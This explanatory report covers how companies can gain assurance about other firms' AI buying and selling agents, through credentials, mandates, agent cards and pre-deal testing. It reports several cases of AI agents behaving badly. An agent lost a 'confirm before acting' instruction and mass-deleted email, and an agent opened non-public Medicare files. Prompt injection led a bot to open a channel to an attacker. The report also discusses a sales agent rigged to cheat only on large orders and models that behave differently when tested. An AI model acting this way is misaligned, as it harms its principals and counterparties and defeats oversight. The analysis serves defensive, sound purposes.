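# Assuring the behaviour of other organisations' AI agents in open markets

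## What it means to have assurance about someone else's agent

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser or an ordering system, observe the result and repeat. Unlike a chatbot that answers once, an agent can try again when its first attempt fails, and it can place orders, accept prices and send money. Companies use agents to buy, sell and negotiate, and the other party may also be an agent, built and run by a different company. Assurance about that agent is justified confidence that it will behave within stated bounds, based on evidence the relying company can check. This confidence is hardest to get in an open market, where agents meet without a common authority or agreed rules that bind them all.

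An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Its operator is whoever configures and runs it. One company is often both, but software vendors now sell ready-made agents. A small firm that rents one becomes its principal, while the vendor chooses the underlying model and can change it. For either party in a deal, the counterparty agent is the agent on the other side, which acts for a different principal.

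Suppose a pump manufacturer has a purchasing agent buy about $40,000 worth of steel brackets every month. The agent finds a parts supplier that the manufacturer has never dealt with. The supplier's sales agent quotes a price and a delivery date and states that the brackets meet the tolerances on the drawing. If the first order goes well, more will follow each month. The purchasing agent has very little to go on besides these messages. It cannot read the sales agent's instructions, it has no record of which model produced the replies, and nothing in the text proves that the supplier owns a factory.

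### How much agents already buy and sell

The buying half of this example exists. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits. People were still negotiating for the suppliers when the report came out in August 2026.

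Consumer shopping has moved faster. On Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026, visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% on the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Shopify's *Entrepreneurship in Action* (2026) reports that merchants using its e-commerce services took 6.6 times as many orders from AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025. In October, Meta told investors that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200, according to press coverage cited in Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026).

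It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counts shoppers who click a link in an AI service and land on a shop's site. A person may well do the buying after such a click. The same measure had grown by 670% a year earlier. Neither Adobe nor Shopify gave AI's share of the total. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Quantum Metric found that automated shopping agents still place far fewer orders than human buyers. There is even less sign of agent activity between businesses, as the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another by design.

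It is still unusual for an agent to bargain with another organisation's agent, but either side can create this situation alone. If a manufacturer builds its purchasing agent to deal with human sales staff, that agent will be dealing with another agent as soon as a supplier starts using one, and nobody has to tell the manufacturer.

### What the buyer gives up as shared rules fall away

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. They use the term singular governance for cases where one organisation governs every agent, as when the manufacturer's purchasing agent talks to its own warehouse agent. The manufacturer can read the instructions and settings of both, keep a single log of their exchanges, and run the pair together in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) for many rounds before any money moves. If either agent misbehaves, the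 manufacturer can switch it off.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework, such as a standing contract or the terms of a marketplace. The framework has a contractual part, which covers obligations, liability and disputes, and a technical part, which covers message formats, identity checks and monitoring. If the manufacturer and the supplier meet in a parts marketplace of this kind, the manufacturer can no longer inspect the sales agent's instructions or model, because they are on the supplier's side of the boundary. Each company now keeps a separate log of its own agent's actions, and after a dispute nobody can join the two logs unless the marketplace provides a common identity system and a record that neither side can alter unnoticed. The companies can test their agents together only if the framework provides for it. Otherwise the manufacturer has to build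 stand-ins for the sales agent, which are only as good as its guesses about how the supplier built the real one. Enforcement depends on a dispute procedure that runs at human speed, while the agents may close a deal in seconds. Once the supplier has shipped the brackets, the manufacturer cannot reverse the order on its own.

The third setting, an open environment, lacks even a framework. The manufacturer has full authority over its own agent but none over the supplier's, and no market rule obliges the supplier to keep a log, take part in a test or answer a complaint. No body has the standing to issue identities to every agent or to shut one down. Contract law still applies in principle, but the manufacturer may not know whom to sue.

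A company chooses its agent's setting when it decides where to deploy the agent, however capable the agent is. It can also move into a setting with looser rules without realising it. If a sales agent sends a link and proposes continuing the negotiation elsewhere, a purchasing agent that follows the link is no longer covered by the marketplace's rules. Security researchers at Zenity Labs, whose work Reid and colleagues cite, showed a version of this with a bot built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Hidden instructions led the bot to open a new chat channel and respond to messages from an attacker's bot.

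### Why the sales agent is unlike a salesman

Purchasing departments have long bought from strangers, and much of what they learned also applies to dealing with AI agents. Reid and colleagues list background checks on suppliers, audit trails and the rule that no one person may both start and approve a large payment. But these practices rely on assumptions about the person at the other end, which causes problems when an AI agent takes that person's place.

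A salesman who dealt honestly in March will probably do so in April, since people change slowly. But the operator of the supplier's sales agent can replace its model or rewrite its instructions overnight, while the agent's name and courteous style stay the same. Everything the manufacturer learned from earlier orders then describes a system that is no longer in use.

An operator can also copy an agent at almost no cost. Each copy has the same flaws, so a fault that would be limited to one human employee appears in every negotiation at once. Changing suppliers may not help much, because many vendors build on the same few commercial models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

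The threat of dismissal, disgrace or a lawsuit restrains a salesman but not an agent. Such threats can restrain the supplier, as the agent's principal, if somebody can trace the agent back to it, but an operator can abandon an identity with a bad record and return under a new one. Identities are easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

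Even an honest supplier's agent may act in ways its principal never specified. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent manage her inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". The inbox was large, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting her email en masse. Human staff also forget instructions, but seldom at that speed, and a colleague can usually ask them why.

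### Assurance, trust, trustworthiness and security

Trust is a stance that one party takes towards another, and trustworthiness is the property that would make that stance correct. Either can exist without the other. The manufacturer may trust a sales agent that goes on to cheat it, or turn away one that would have delivered every bracket on time. Assurance is meant to match the manufacturer's trust to the agent's trustworthiness by providing evidence that accurately indicates how the agent will behave.

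The words "within stated bounds" matter in the definition because no test could settle whether the sales agent is trustworthy in general. A buyer can check whether the agent quotes delivery dates only for stock that the supplier holds, or whether it keeps to an agreed price. Assurance about one such bound need not extend to another.

Reid and colleagues use "assurance" in two ways. Their glossary defines it as any activity that builds justified confidence in an agent system, including evaluation, audit, conformance testing and red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers). In their account of risk, it means checking that the safeguards around agents work, rather than checking the agents themselves. This narrower sense is useful because the manufacturer may never find out much about the sales agent, but it can check whether its own spending limit holds.

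Security is a separate property, namely how well a system resists people who try to subvert it. The loss of Yue's email involved no attacker. Stewart Gloster and colleagues compare it with a case in which someone sends an email containing a command, and the agent that reads it obeys as though its user had given the command. A secure agent would resist this attack but could still lose a user's email. It could also faithfully serve a dishonest principal. If the supplier has instructed its sales agent to overstate the quality of the steel, better defences make the agent more likely to mislead the manufacturer as instructed.

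### The case for treating every stranger as hostile

Reid and colleagues say trust can come from direct knowledge of the counterparty (provenance), a third party's word (mediation), or inference from how the counterparty has behaved. Direct knowledge is lost when a dealing crosses the company boundary, and mediation is lost when there is no shared framework. They argue that in an open environment the trustworthiness of a counterparty "may be unknowable", and that the most reliable course is to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it looks at first. The steps below set out this argument and apply it to the brackets.

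1. The manufacturer has no direct knowledge of how the supplier's operator built, instructs and runs the sales agent.
2. No third party whose word the manufacturer has reason to accept vouches for the agent.
3. Inference from behaviour needs many dealings, and a dishonest operator can arrange the behaviour so as to mislead.
4. So the manufacturer may have no reliable way to learn whether the agent is trustworthy.
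5. Misplaced trust would cost the manufacturer more than needless caution.
6. So it should deal with the agent as if the agent might be hostile.

"Hostile" describes conduct and implies nothing about intent. It covers a cheating principal, an agent that an outsider has hijacked, and an agent whose errors happen to cost the buyer money. These cases can look the same to the buyer.

Reid and colleagues do not spell out the fifth step, but the conclusion needs it, since ignorance alone is not a reason to be careful. A rough calculation shows when care is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the sales agent is hostile, *L* the loss if it is and the manufacturer has taken no care, and *c* the cost of taking care. If care prevents the whole loss, it is worth taking whenever *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. With $40,000 at risk and $200 spent on precautions, that happens once *p* passes 0.5%, and few buyers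 could claim to know that a stranger is safer than that. For a trial order of $2,000 with the same precautions, the threshold rises to 10%. The advice is therefore strong for large orders but much weaker for small ones. The calculation also leaves out the harm to honest suppliers, who have no way to earn better terms if every buyer treats every seller as a suspect.

The evidence for the third step comes mostly from games. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the time, although the game is roughly even between competent human players. In another experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These results are evidence against judging a counterparty by its conversation. They matter less for a trade in steel brackets, where the manufacturer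 can measure what arrives. The third step still applies there, because a supplier can deliver nine good orders so that it can cheat on the tenth, but this costs far more money than deceiving a buyer through conversation.

The fourth step overstates the buyer's problem. Assurance requires only enough evidence that the agent will keep to a few stated bounds on a $40,000 order, and a manufacturer may be able to gather that even if it cannot discover whether the agent is trustworthy. Whether it can depends on the quality of the evidence from tests, certificates, past dealings and other sources.

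The second step describes institutions, which can change. Reid and colleagues compare the current situation to that of websites before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service whose certificates let a browser confirm which site it has reached. Cryptographic standards for doing something similar with agents exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer. Payment networks have made a start. According to Birch, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact. A merchant can tell from an agent's registration that the network knows it, but Birch points out that registration alone gives no portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is or what the principal has authorised. A manufacturer about to commit $40,000 to a stranger would want proof of both before asking anything else.

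## Knowing who is behind an agent and what it may agree to

A company that meets an unfamiliar agent wants to know whether it is the same agent as last time, who its principal is, what it may commit that principal to, and whether it will behave. With a human salesman, a business card and a call to his office go some way towards answering all four questions, but with an agent, answering one does not settle the others. The supplier could know for certain that an order comes from the manufacturer's purchasing agent and that the agent may spend $40,000, and the order could still be for the wrong brackets.

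Credentials can help with everything on this list except behaviour. A credential is a signed statement about who an agent belongs to or what it may do. To sign a statement, the issuer attaches a mark that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The mark shows whose key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the agent will act in future. Credentials are also less reliable than they seem for confirming that an agent is the same one as last time, because an operator can keep the key and replace the model that uses it.

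### One order, step by step

The supplier has as much reason to be careful as the manufacturer, since it is about to ship $40,000 of steel to a company it has never met. Websites usually recognise automated visitors by the software name they give or by their internet address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that neither works well, because anyone can copy a name and an address at a cloud provider may reveal little about which customer is renting it. An agent could instead agree a secret with every site it visits, but this is impractical beyond a few partners.

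Their alternative is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It covers the first three steps below. The other two follow the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as Google published it in September 2025.

1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys. It gives the private key to its purchasing agent and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
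2. The agent adds three lines to each message it sends to the supplier's server. One holds the signature. Another lists the parts of the message that the signature covers, the times at which it begins and expires, and a fingerprint of the key. The last gives the address of the public key.
3. The supplier's server fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature. It has to file each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise a dishonest agent could sign with its own key, give the manufacturer's address, and have its order attributed to the manufacturer.
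4. The agent presents a mandate, which is a signed statement of what its principal allows it to buy. If nobody at the manufacturer will be present to approve the purchase, the manufacturer signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The supplier signs a "cart" that lists the goods and the price. It then checks the manufacturer's signature and whether the cart falls within the limits.
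5. A separate "payment mandate" goes to the payment network and the buyer's bank. It shows them that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

The signature check in the third step shows the supplier only that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not reveal who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If the keys are at a standard location on a domain, whoever runs the domain vouches for them, but the supplier still has to find out whether that domain belongs to a real pump manufacturer.

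Meunier and Major propose that the signing key should belong to the agent's provider. If a small firm rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor, the signature may therefore lead to the vendor, whose other customers' agents may sign in the same way. The supplier then recognises the vendor but does not know the principal. A message can carry signatures from both companies, with one covering the other, but this shows only that the inner signature was present, not that the vendor is authorised to act for the firm.

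A valid signature also does not necessarily show that the agent approved the order it is attached to. The signature has to cover only the name of the supplier's site and the address of the key, so it can be reused on any other message to the same site until it expires, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. Someone who obtained a signed request for a price list could attach its signature to an order for 10,000 brackets. The agent can prevent this by also signing a digest, a short code computed from the message's contents that changes if the contents change. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A supplier that takes orders should require a signed digest, and should also ask for a number that it accepts only once, since an exact copy of a genuine order would otherwise be accepted.

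The card networks also approve agents themselves. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature, with a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Merchants look up the key in a directory of agents that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents tokens, which are numbers that replace the buyer's card number and work only for a particular agent. Registration does not close the gap in legal proof that Birch identified, and it is of little use to a supplier that sells on invoice.

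The manufacturer also needs proof from the supplier. Web Bot Auth covers the requests an agent sends, but a sales agent on the supplier's own website mostly sends replies. The site's ordinary web certificate ties those replies to a domain. The signed cart is more valuable because it commits the supplier to a price and a description of the goods. If the supplier later claims that its agent misquoted, the manufacturer can produce the supplier's signature.

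### Why no issuer is widely trusted

Two World Wide Web Consortium standards would let companies prove such things without a payment network. A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder can create without a central registry, and it points to a document listing the holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that an issuer gives to a holder, who can show it to anyone. The recipient can check the signature without contacting the issuer.

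Suppose the official company register issues a credential stating that an identifier belongs to the pump manufacturer. The manufacturer then signs a credential stating that its purchasing agent may order up to $40,000 of parts a month. The supplier can follow this chain from the agent to the manufacturer and on to the register, but it needs some other reason to trust the register itself. A fraudster could invent a company, an agent and a register, and their credentials would pass every cryptographic check.

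Reid and colleagues' comparison with Let's Encrypt helps explain why agents have no universally accepted equivalent of the company register. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain, which a machine can do in seconds at almost no cost. An issuer for agents would have to check that a company exists and that the person asking speaks for it. These checks may need human work, the rules differ between countries, and the issuer could face claims for its mistakes.

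Web certificates also had the backing of browser makers, a handful of companies that decide which issuers browsers accept, and their choice binds nearly every website. Agents reach one another through many kinds of software, so nobody can make that choice for all of them. An issuer could also vouch for the principal at most, not for the agent's spending limit, which may change from week to week and which only the principal knows.

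A government could appoint issuers. The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft US bill, would allow the Federal Trade Commission to authorise independent certification bodies, which would help vet agents before they act for consumers on large online platforms. The commission could also set terms for what such agents may access in particular commercial settings. The bill is about consumers and large platforms, so even if it became law, a manufacturer and a parts supplier would probably need another issuer.

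### Why authority is hard to take back

A signed credential stays valid even if its issuer later wants to withdraw it. The manufacturer can delete its own copy of a mandate, but this doesn't affect the copies held by its agent or a supplier. Keys have the same problem. If a thief copies the purchasing agent's key, the manufacturer can remove that key from its website, but a supplier that checks messages against a stored list will keep accepting the key until it fetches the list again.

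One remedy is to make credentials expire quickly. If the manufacturer issues its agent a new 24-hour mandate each day and withdraws the agent's authority at a random moment, the last mandate remains usable for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. Hourly mandates cut the average to 30 minutes, but the manufacturer has to issue 24 times as many, and an hour's outage in its signing system stops all purchasing.

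Alternatively, the supplier can ask the issuer at the moment of sale whether the mandate is still valid. Each sale then depends on a service being online, and the issuer may learn whom the agent is dealing with. If the supplier refuses orders when no answer comes, an outage halts trade, but if it accepts them, someone with a withdrawn mandate can still buy by blocking the query.

Reid and colleagues give an example in which an agent's authority changes during a deal. A company sends an agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware and permits it to spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, someone at the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the system that manages permissions. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The company's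 practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

The seller did nothing wrong and could not have seen the correction, which was made inside the buyer's systems. A signed mandate would not have solved the problem and could even have weakened the buyer's case, because the agent would have been carrying a document valid for $20,000 and the buyer would have been disputing its own signature.

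Reid and colleagues propose that the agent should confirm its authority again just before it commits. This would have caught the error, since the correction came well before the close, but it still leaves a short gap between the check and the commitment. The buyer can remove that gap by keeping the signing key away from the agent. The agent then proposes an order, and the permissions system checks it against the current limit and signs it in the same operation. For this to work, the seller has to refuse any order without a fresh signature.

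Signing each order separately would also address the problem that a mandate's limit does not shrink as the agent spends. An agent with a $20,000 mandate can place a $20,000 order with each of two suppliers on the same afternoon. Each supplier can check everything it was given and find its order within the limit, yet the buyer ends up owing $40,000. Some central system has to track the total spent, and for a company that buys on invoice, the obvious candidate is its own permissions system.

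The two agents may also disagree about what they have agreed to. "Delivery on 1 May" could mean that the brackets leave the supplier's factory that day or arrive at the manufacturer's. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared vocabulary for such terms, and a structured acknowledgement from both agents before either commits, so that people on both sides have something definite to review. They also suggest a cooling-off period. A marketplace can impose one on everybody through its rules, but in an open market the manufacturer has to negotiate it with each supplier, and a supplier that has set aside stock or booked subcontractors may want a higher price.

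### When a known operator's agent misbehaves

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, according to SBS News in September and The Straits Times in October. OpenAI is one of the best-known operators, so not knowing who was behind the agent can hardly explain the incident.

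Even if the agent had signed every request and the portal had verified every signature, the agent could have opened the same files. To prevent that, a portal needs its own rule about which files a visitor may open, and software that enforces the rule. A credential can identify the visitor to that software, but it cannot protect the files if the rule is missing or the enforcement is faulty.

Knowing the operator is more useful after an incident. The government heard of this one at least ten weeks after it happened. With signed requests, the portal's staff could have searched their own records for everything OpenAI's agents had done, without waiting for a report. They would also have known whom to call. An operator that expects this has a reason to be careful if it values its reputation. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another,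 so a less prominent operator can escape a bad record this way.

### How businesses respond

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights without its authorisation. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that an agent needs prior written permission to access the airline's website or app, even if a traveller has willingly given it a password and is watching it work. The ban also covers bookings through travel agencies and aggregators, and United says it will cancel improper bookings without notice. At the time, it had announced no agreements with outside booking agents.

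United's stated reasons for banning AI agents from booking flights are partly about authority. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United warns that shared account credentials can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases or use of frequent-flyer miles. These are sensible objections to sharing passwords, because an agent with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can do, and the airline may be unable to tell the two apart. A mandate limited to one flight below a stated price would remove much of this risk. It would not address United's other legal concern, that passengers must personally acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no prohibited items.

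It would not answer the commercial objection either. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he did not want "to create another middleman". Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United probably wants to avoid paying for a surge of them from bots. An agent with perfect credentials would still be a middleman and still run searches.

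Delta is only partly open to agents, although press coverage has contrasted it with United. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Bloomberg that Delta can recognise agents and will answer their questions about fares, but is more careful about actions such as checking in. "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is," he said, in remarks that Shaikh reports in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. Delta knows its customer but has no settled way to establish that a given agent acts for her. Southwest's software makes a similar distinction. Since October, customers have been able to search for its flights inside ChatGPT, but they complete the purchase on Southwest's own website.

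Other companies are also split. JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customer accounts a month before United's announcement, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse while Walmart has partnered with it. So far these decisions affect few transactions. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides, or about one in 635,000. Companies lose little business by turning agents away at this volume, and their policies may change if the numbers grow.

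Blanket bans give agents a reason to hide, which affects all of these schemes. Web Bot Auth is voluntary, and Meunier and Major designed it for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, an agent does better to use an ordinary browser and pass for a person. The site then loses the honest agents but still gets some of the dishonest ones. Delta's approach gives agents less reason to hide, since one that identifies itself can at least get an answer about fares.

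For the manufacturer and the supplier, United's demand for written permission may be a better model than its ban. Before the first large order, someone at each company can look up the other in an official register, call a number listed there, and exchange the agents' public keys and spending limits in a signed contract. This might take a few hours, which is reasonable for an order of $40,000 a month but not for a single box of screws. Each company would then know who is behind the other's agent and what its limit is, without needing a global issuer. The manufacturer would still have no evidence about whether the sales agent quotes honest delivery dates.

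## Testing an agent before dealing with it

Pre-deal evaluation means putting an agent through trials with checkable results before much money depends on how it behaves. The manufacturer can use it to try to find out whether the supplier's sales agent gets its delivery dates right, which a signed contract and an entry in an official register do not show.

The manufacturer can run such trials on the sales agent or on its own purchasing agent. It might ask the sales agent for quotes on parts whose price and availability it already knows. If the sales agent does well, the manufacturer has some reason to rely on it. It might also have its purchasing agent negotiate in a sandbox with sellers built to cheat. If the purchasing agent does well, the manufacturer can expect to lose little even if the sales agent cheats. The manufacturer can read its own agent's instructions and logs and repeat a trial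 thousands of times, but it can only send the sales agent messages and read the replies.

### What an agent card leaves out

To test an agent, a buyer first needs to know what it is supposed to do. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, in 2025. Under A2A, an agent publishes an agent card, a structured file that gives its name, address and skills. A sample card in *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), a blog post from the software company Red Hat, describes a weather agent with a single skill, which has a one-line description, a few tags and an example question. The bracket supplier's card might list a skill called "quote parts" in the same way.

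Other agents use these cards to find a suitable agent and send it work. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that a card has no field for how often the agent's answers are right, which requests it handles badly, what evidence supports the listed skills or when that evidence expires. A supplier whose sales agent reads live stock levels can publish the same card as one whose agent guesses. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that this is a general problem in open networks, where agents may advertise capabilities that nobody can verify before dealing with them.

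### How unchecked claims drive out careful sellers

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof analysed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers do not. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a car with hidden faults. Mittal argues that agent cards create the same kind of market.

Suppose half of all sales agents answer correctly 92% of the time, because their suppliers paid to connect them to stock and production records, and the other half answer correctly only 55% of the time. All their cards list the same skill. A buyer who cannot tell the agents apart has to treat each one as right 73.5% of the time, the average. The careful suppliers then win no more business than the careless ones, but they still have to pay for the connection. Some stop paying, and others leave to serve customers who already know them. The average falls, buyers offer less, and more careful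 suppliers give up. Mittal proves that if claims are free to make and nobody checks them, they cannot separate careful suppliers from careless ones, because careless suppliers would copy any wording that earned more trust. So no supplier gains by paying to be careful.

Mittal proposes three remedies, all from the economics literature:

- **Signalling:** the seller publishes a claim that would be expensive to fake. Instead of listing a skill, the card might state that the agent was right 91% of the time on a named public test, with the sample size, the date, the software version and an expiry date.
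- **Screening:** the buyer sets a task whose answer it already knows. The manufacturer could ask for 5,000 brackets of a type that the supplier stopped making last year, and an agent that promises them in two weeks has failed. A third party could also run the tests once for many buyers and issue a certificate.
- **Reputation:** buyers remember results, so a seller who bluffs today loses orders later.

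These remedies work only if they make bluffing unprofitable. Let *g* be what a careless seller gains when buyers take it for a careful one, *h* what a careful seller spends to pass the buyers' checks, and *c* the extra that a careless seller must spend to pass them. Sellers have a reason to advertise honestly if *h* is no more than *g* and *h* + *c* is greater than *g*. If a reputation for accuracy is worth $2,000 a month to a parts supplier and the checks cost a careful supplier $200 a month, they must cost a careless one more than $2,000 a month. A careless supplier might pass by having an employee answer the test questions by hand, so buyers would need to ask enough questions, at unpredictable times, to make this expensive.

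Mittal also ran a simulation, averaged over 24 runs, in which careful sellers were again 92% reliable and careless ones 55%, and half the sellers started out careful. Without checks, the reliability buyers got fell to 55% within a few rounds, and almost no sellers still paid to be careful. When bluffing cost 1.5 times what it gained, buyers got nearly 92% reliability, and about 58% of sellers paid to be careful. The market switched between these outcomes at the point where the cost of bluffing equalled the gain. Mittal stresses that the simulation contains no language models and that he chose the reliability figures himself. It therefore confirms that the mathematics works as described, but isn't evidence that real agent markets are collapsing.

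There are two reasons to expect a milder outcome for brackets, or at least a different one. In the model, a false claim carries no penalty, whereas a supplier that signs a quote with a delivery date may owe damages if it misses the date. Sellers in the model also know how reliable they are, but Mittal describes the typical fault as an agent that sincerely overrates itself, and the threat of a penalty will not deter a supplier from making a claim it believes. A test would still catch this error because it measures what the agent does.

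### Comparing an agent's card with its conduct

AgentTrust, an open-source tool from Red Hat, tests whether an agent complies with its card by generating three kinds of question from it. For the weather agent, some questions fall within the listed skill, such as what the weather is in Paris. Others are plainly outside it, such as a request to schedule a meeting. The rest are near misses, such as how much snow Boston got last winter, which is about past weather rather than current conditions. A separate language model grades each reply between 0 and 1 for compliance with the card.

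If the tester has access to the agent's internal logs, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. It works out the normal pattern of tool use from the questions within the listed skill, then adjusts the grades. An agent that uses a declared tool on a request it should have refused loses half its grade for that question. An agent that answers from memory when it should have looked something up gets zero for the question, and a single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's whole score to zero.

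Red Hat describes three ways in which agents departed from their cards. The weather agent, when asked about hiking trails near Denver, fetched the weather but also recommended trails. In another case, an agent refused a request outside its scope, but its logs showed that it had already used undeclared tools. An agent could also answer a question about the weather in Tokyo with general remarks on the climate, without looking up current conditions. Violations were most common on the near misses. Red Hat gives no counts or rates, so its findings don't establish how often these failures occur.

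The manufacturer could write the same kinds of question for the sales agent. A request for a price on 5,000 brackets is within scope, a request to translate a letter is outside it, and a question about whether the bracket will hold a 300 kg pump is a near miss, because an engineer should answer it. But the manufacturer would see only the replies, so it would miss an agent that used undeclared tools and then politely refused. Red Hat considers this the hardest violation to detect without logs.

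AgentTrust also has limits that access to the logs would not remove. It tests single questions and answers, while a negotiation runs over many messages. Its grader is itself a language model and may share the tested agent's blind spots, as Red Hat acknowledges. AgentTrust could also give a high score to an agent that keeps to its card but lies, such as a sales agent that only quotes for parts but gives false delivery dates in every quote.

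### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the manufacturer sends the sales agent 300 test requests and finds every answer correct. The agent may still fail sometimes and have been lucky. If it fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

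(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials with no failures, the manufacturer can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. To put the rate below 0.01%, it needs 30,000 such trials. The 95% means that an agent with a higher failure rate would get through the trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. If one of the 300 answers is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

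In the earlier calculation, $200 of precautions on a $40,000 order paid for themselves once the chance of losing the money passed 0.5%. The manufacturer would need 600 clean trials to lower the limit that far. At one order a month, 600 real orders would take 50 years, so the trials have to be messages. These cost very little to send, but a supplier may well block a stranger that asks for 600 quotes and buys nothing.

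The trials also have to be independent and varied. If the manufacturer sends the same question 300 times, it learns a lot about how the agent answers that question but little about how it answers others. Even a varied set of trials supports conclusions only about requests like those in the set.

### From behaviour in tests to behaviour in deals

To rely on a test, the manufacturer has to accept an argument of the following kind.

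1. The trials resemble the deals that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The agent behaves the same way in trials as in deals.
3. Nobody has changed the agent since the trials.
4. So the agent will behave in deals as it did in the trials.

The manufacturer can make the trials more realistic by basing them on its own past orders. It has less control over changes to the agent, so test results become less reliable as they age. Even if the trials are realistic and the agent hasn't changed, the argument can fail because the agent may treat trials differently from real deals.

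A sales agent could be honest on every order below $1,000 and cheat on every order above it. If the manufacturer places 300 trial orders for $100 of brackets each, at a total cost of $30,000, every one will arrive on time and to specification. The calculation above would then put the failure rate below 1%, which is correct for orders of this size. But if the manufacturer then orders $40,000 of brackets, it will receive scrap. The supplier's operator could arrange this with one line in the agent's instructions. The agent would not have to recognise that it is being tested, because its behaviour depends on the size of the order. The policy also makes commercial sense for a dishonest supplier, which would gain very little by cheating on $100 and would lose the chance to cheat on $40,000.

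The manufacturer could run trials above $1,000, but 300 such orders would cost over $300,000, and it doesn't know where the threshold is. The supplier could have set it at $10,000, or made the agent's behaviour depend on something else, such as whether the buyer inspects deliveries. The more closely a trial resembles a real deal, the more money the manufacturer puts at risk, and a trial identical to the deal would risk the full amount.

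A test can show that an agent is capable of something, but not that it is incapable of it. If a sales agent gives one false delivery date in a trial, the company testing it knows that it can give false dates, whereas ten thousand correct dates show only that it gave correct dates under the conditions of those trials. Reid and colleagues make a related distinction between capability, what an agent can do, and propensity, what it tends to do under the conditions in which it will work. They argue that the less a company knows about those conditions, the more it has to rely on testing capability. With a stranger's agent, that means planning for whatever the agent could do.

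Researchers have found that language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so test results can be unreliable even if the operator is honest.

Testing is still worthwhile, because incompetence is easier to detect than cheating. An agent that misreads drawings will probably misread them in trials too, since it has no reason to be more careful there. It may still make more mistakes on larger orders, because a $40,000 order is likely to have more line items and longer messages than a $100 one. The manufacturer should vary the length and complexity of its test requests, which costs almost nothing.

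### Joint tests and stand-ins

If both companies put their agents in a shared sandbox, the purchasing agent could place a $40,000 order without any money changing hands. A sales agent that cheats on orders above $1,000 would cheat there too, unless it or its operator could tell that the order was not real. Reid and colleagues recommend that shared frameworks provide such an environment, make joint testing compulsory and give every participant the results. They argue that some failures, including deceptive bargaining, appear only when the agents' goals truly conflict, a conflict that one company cannot easily reproduce with its own agents.

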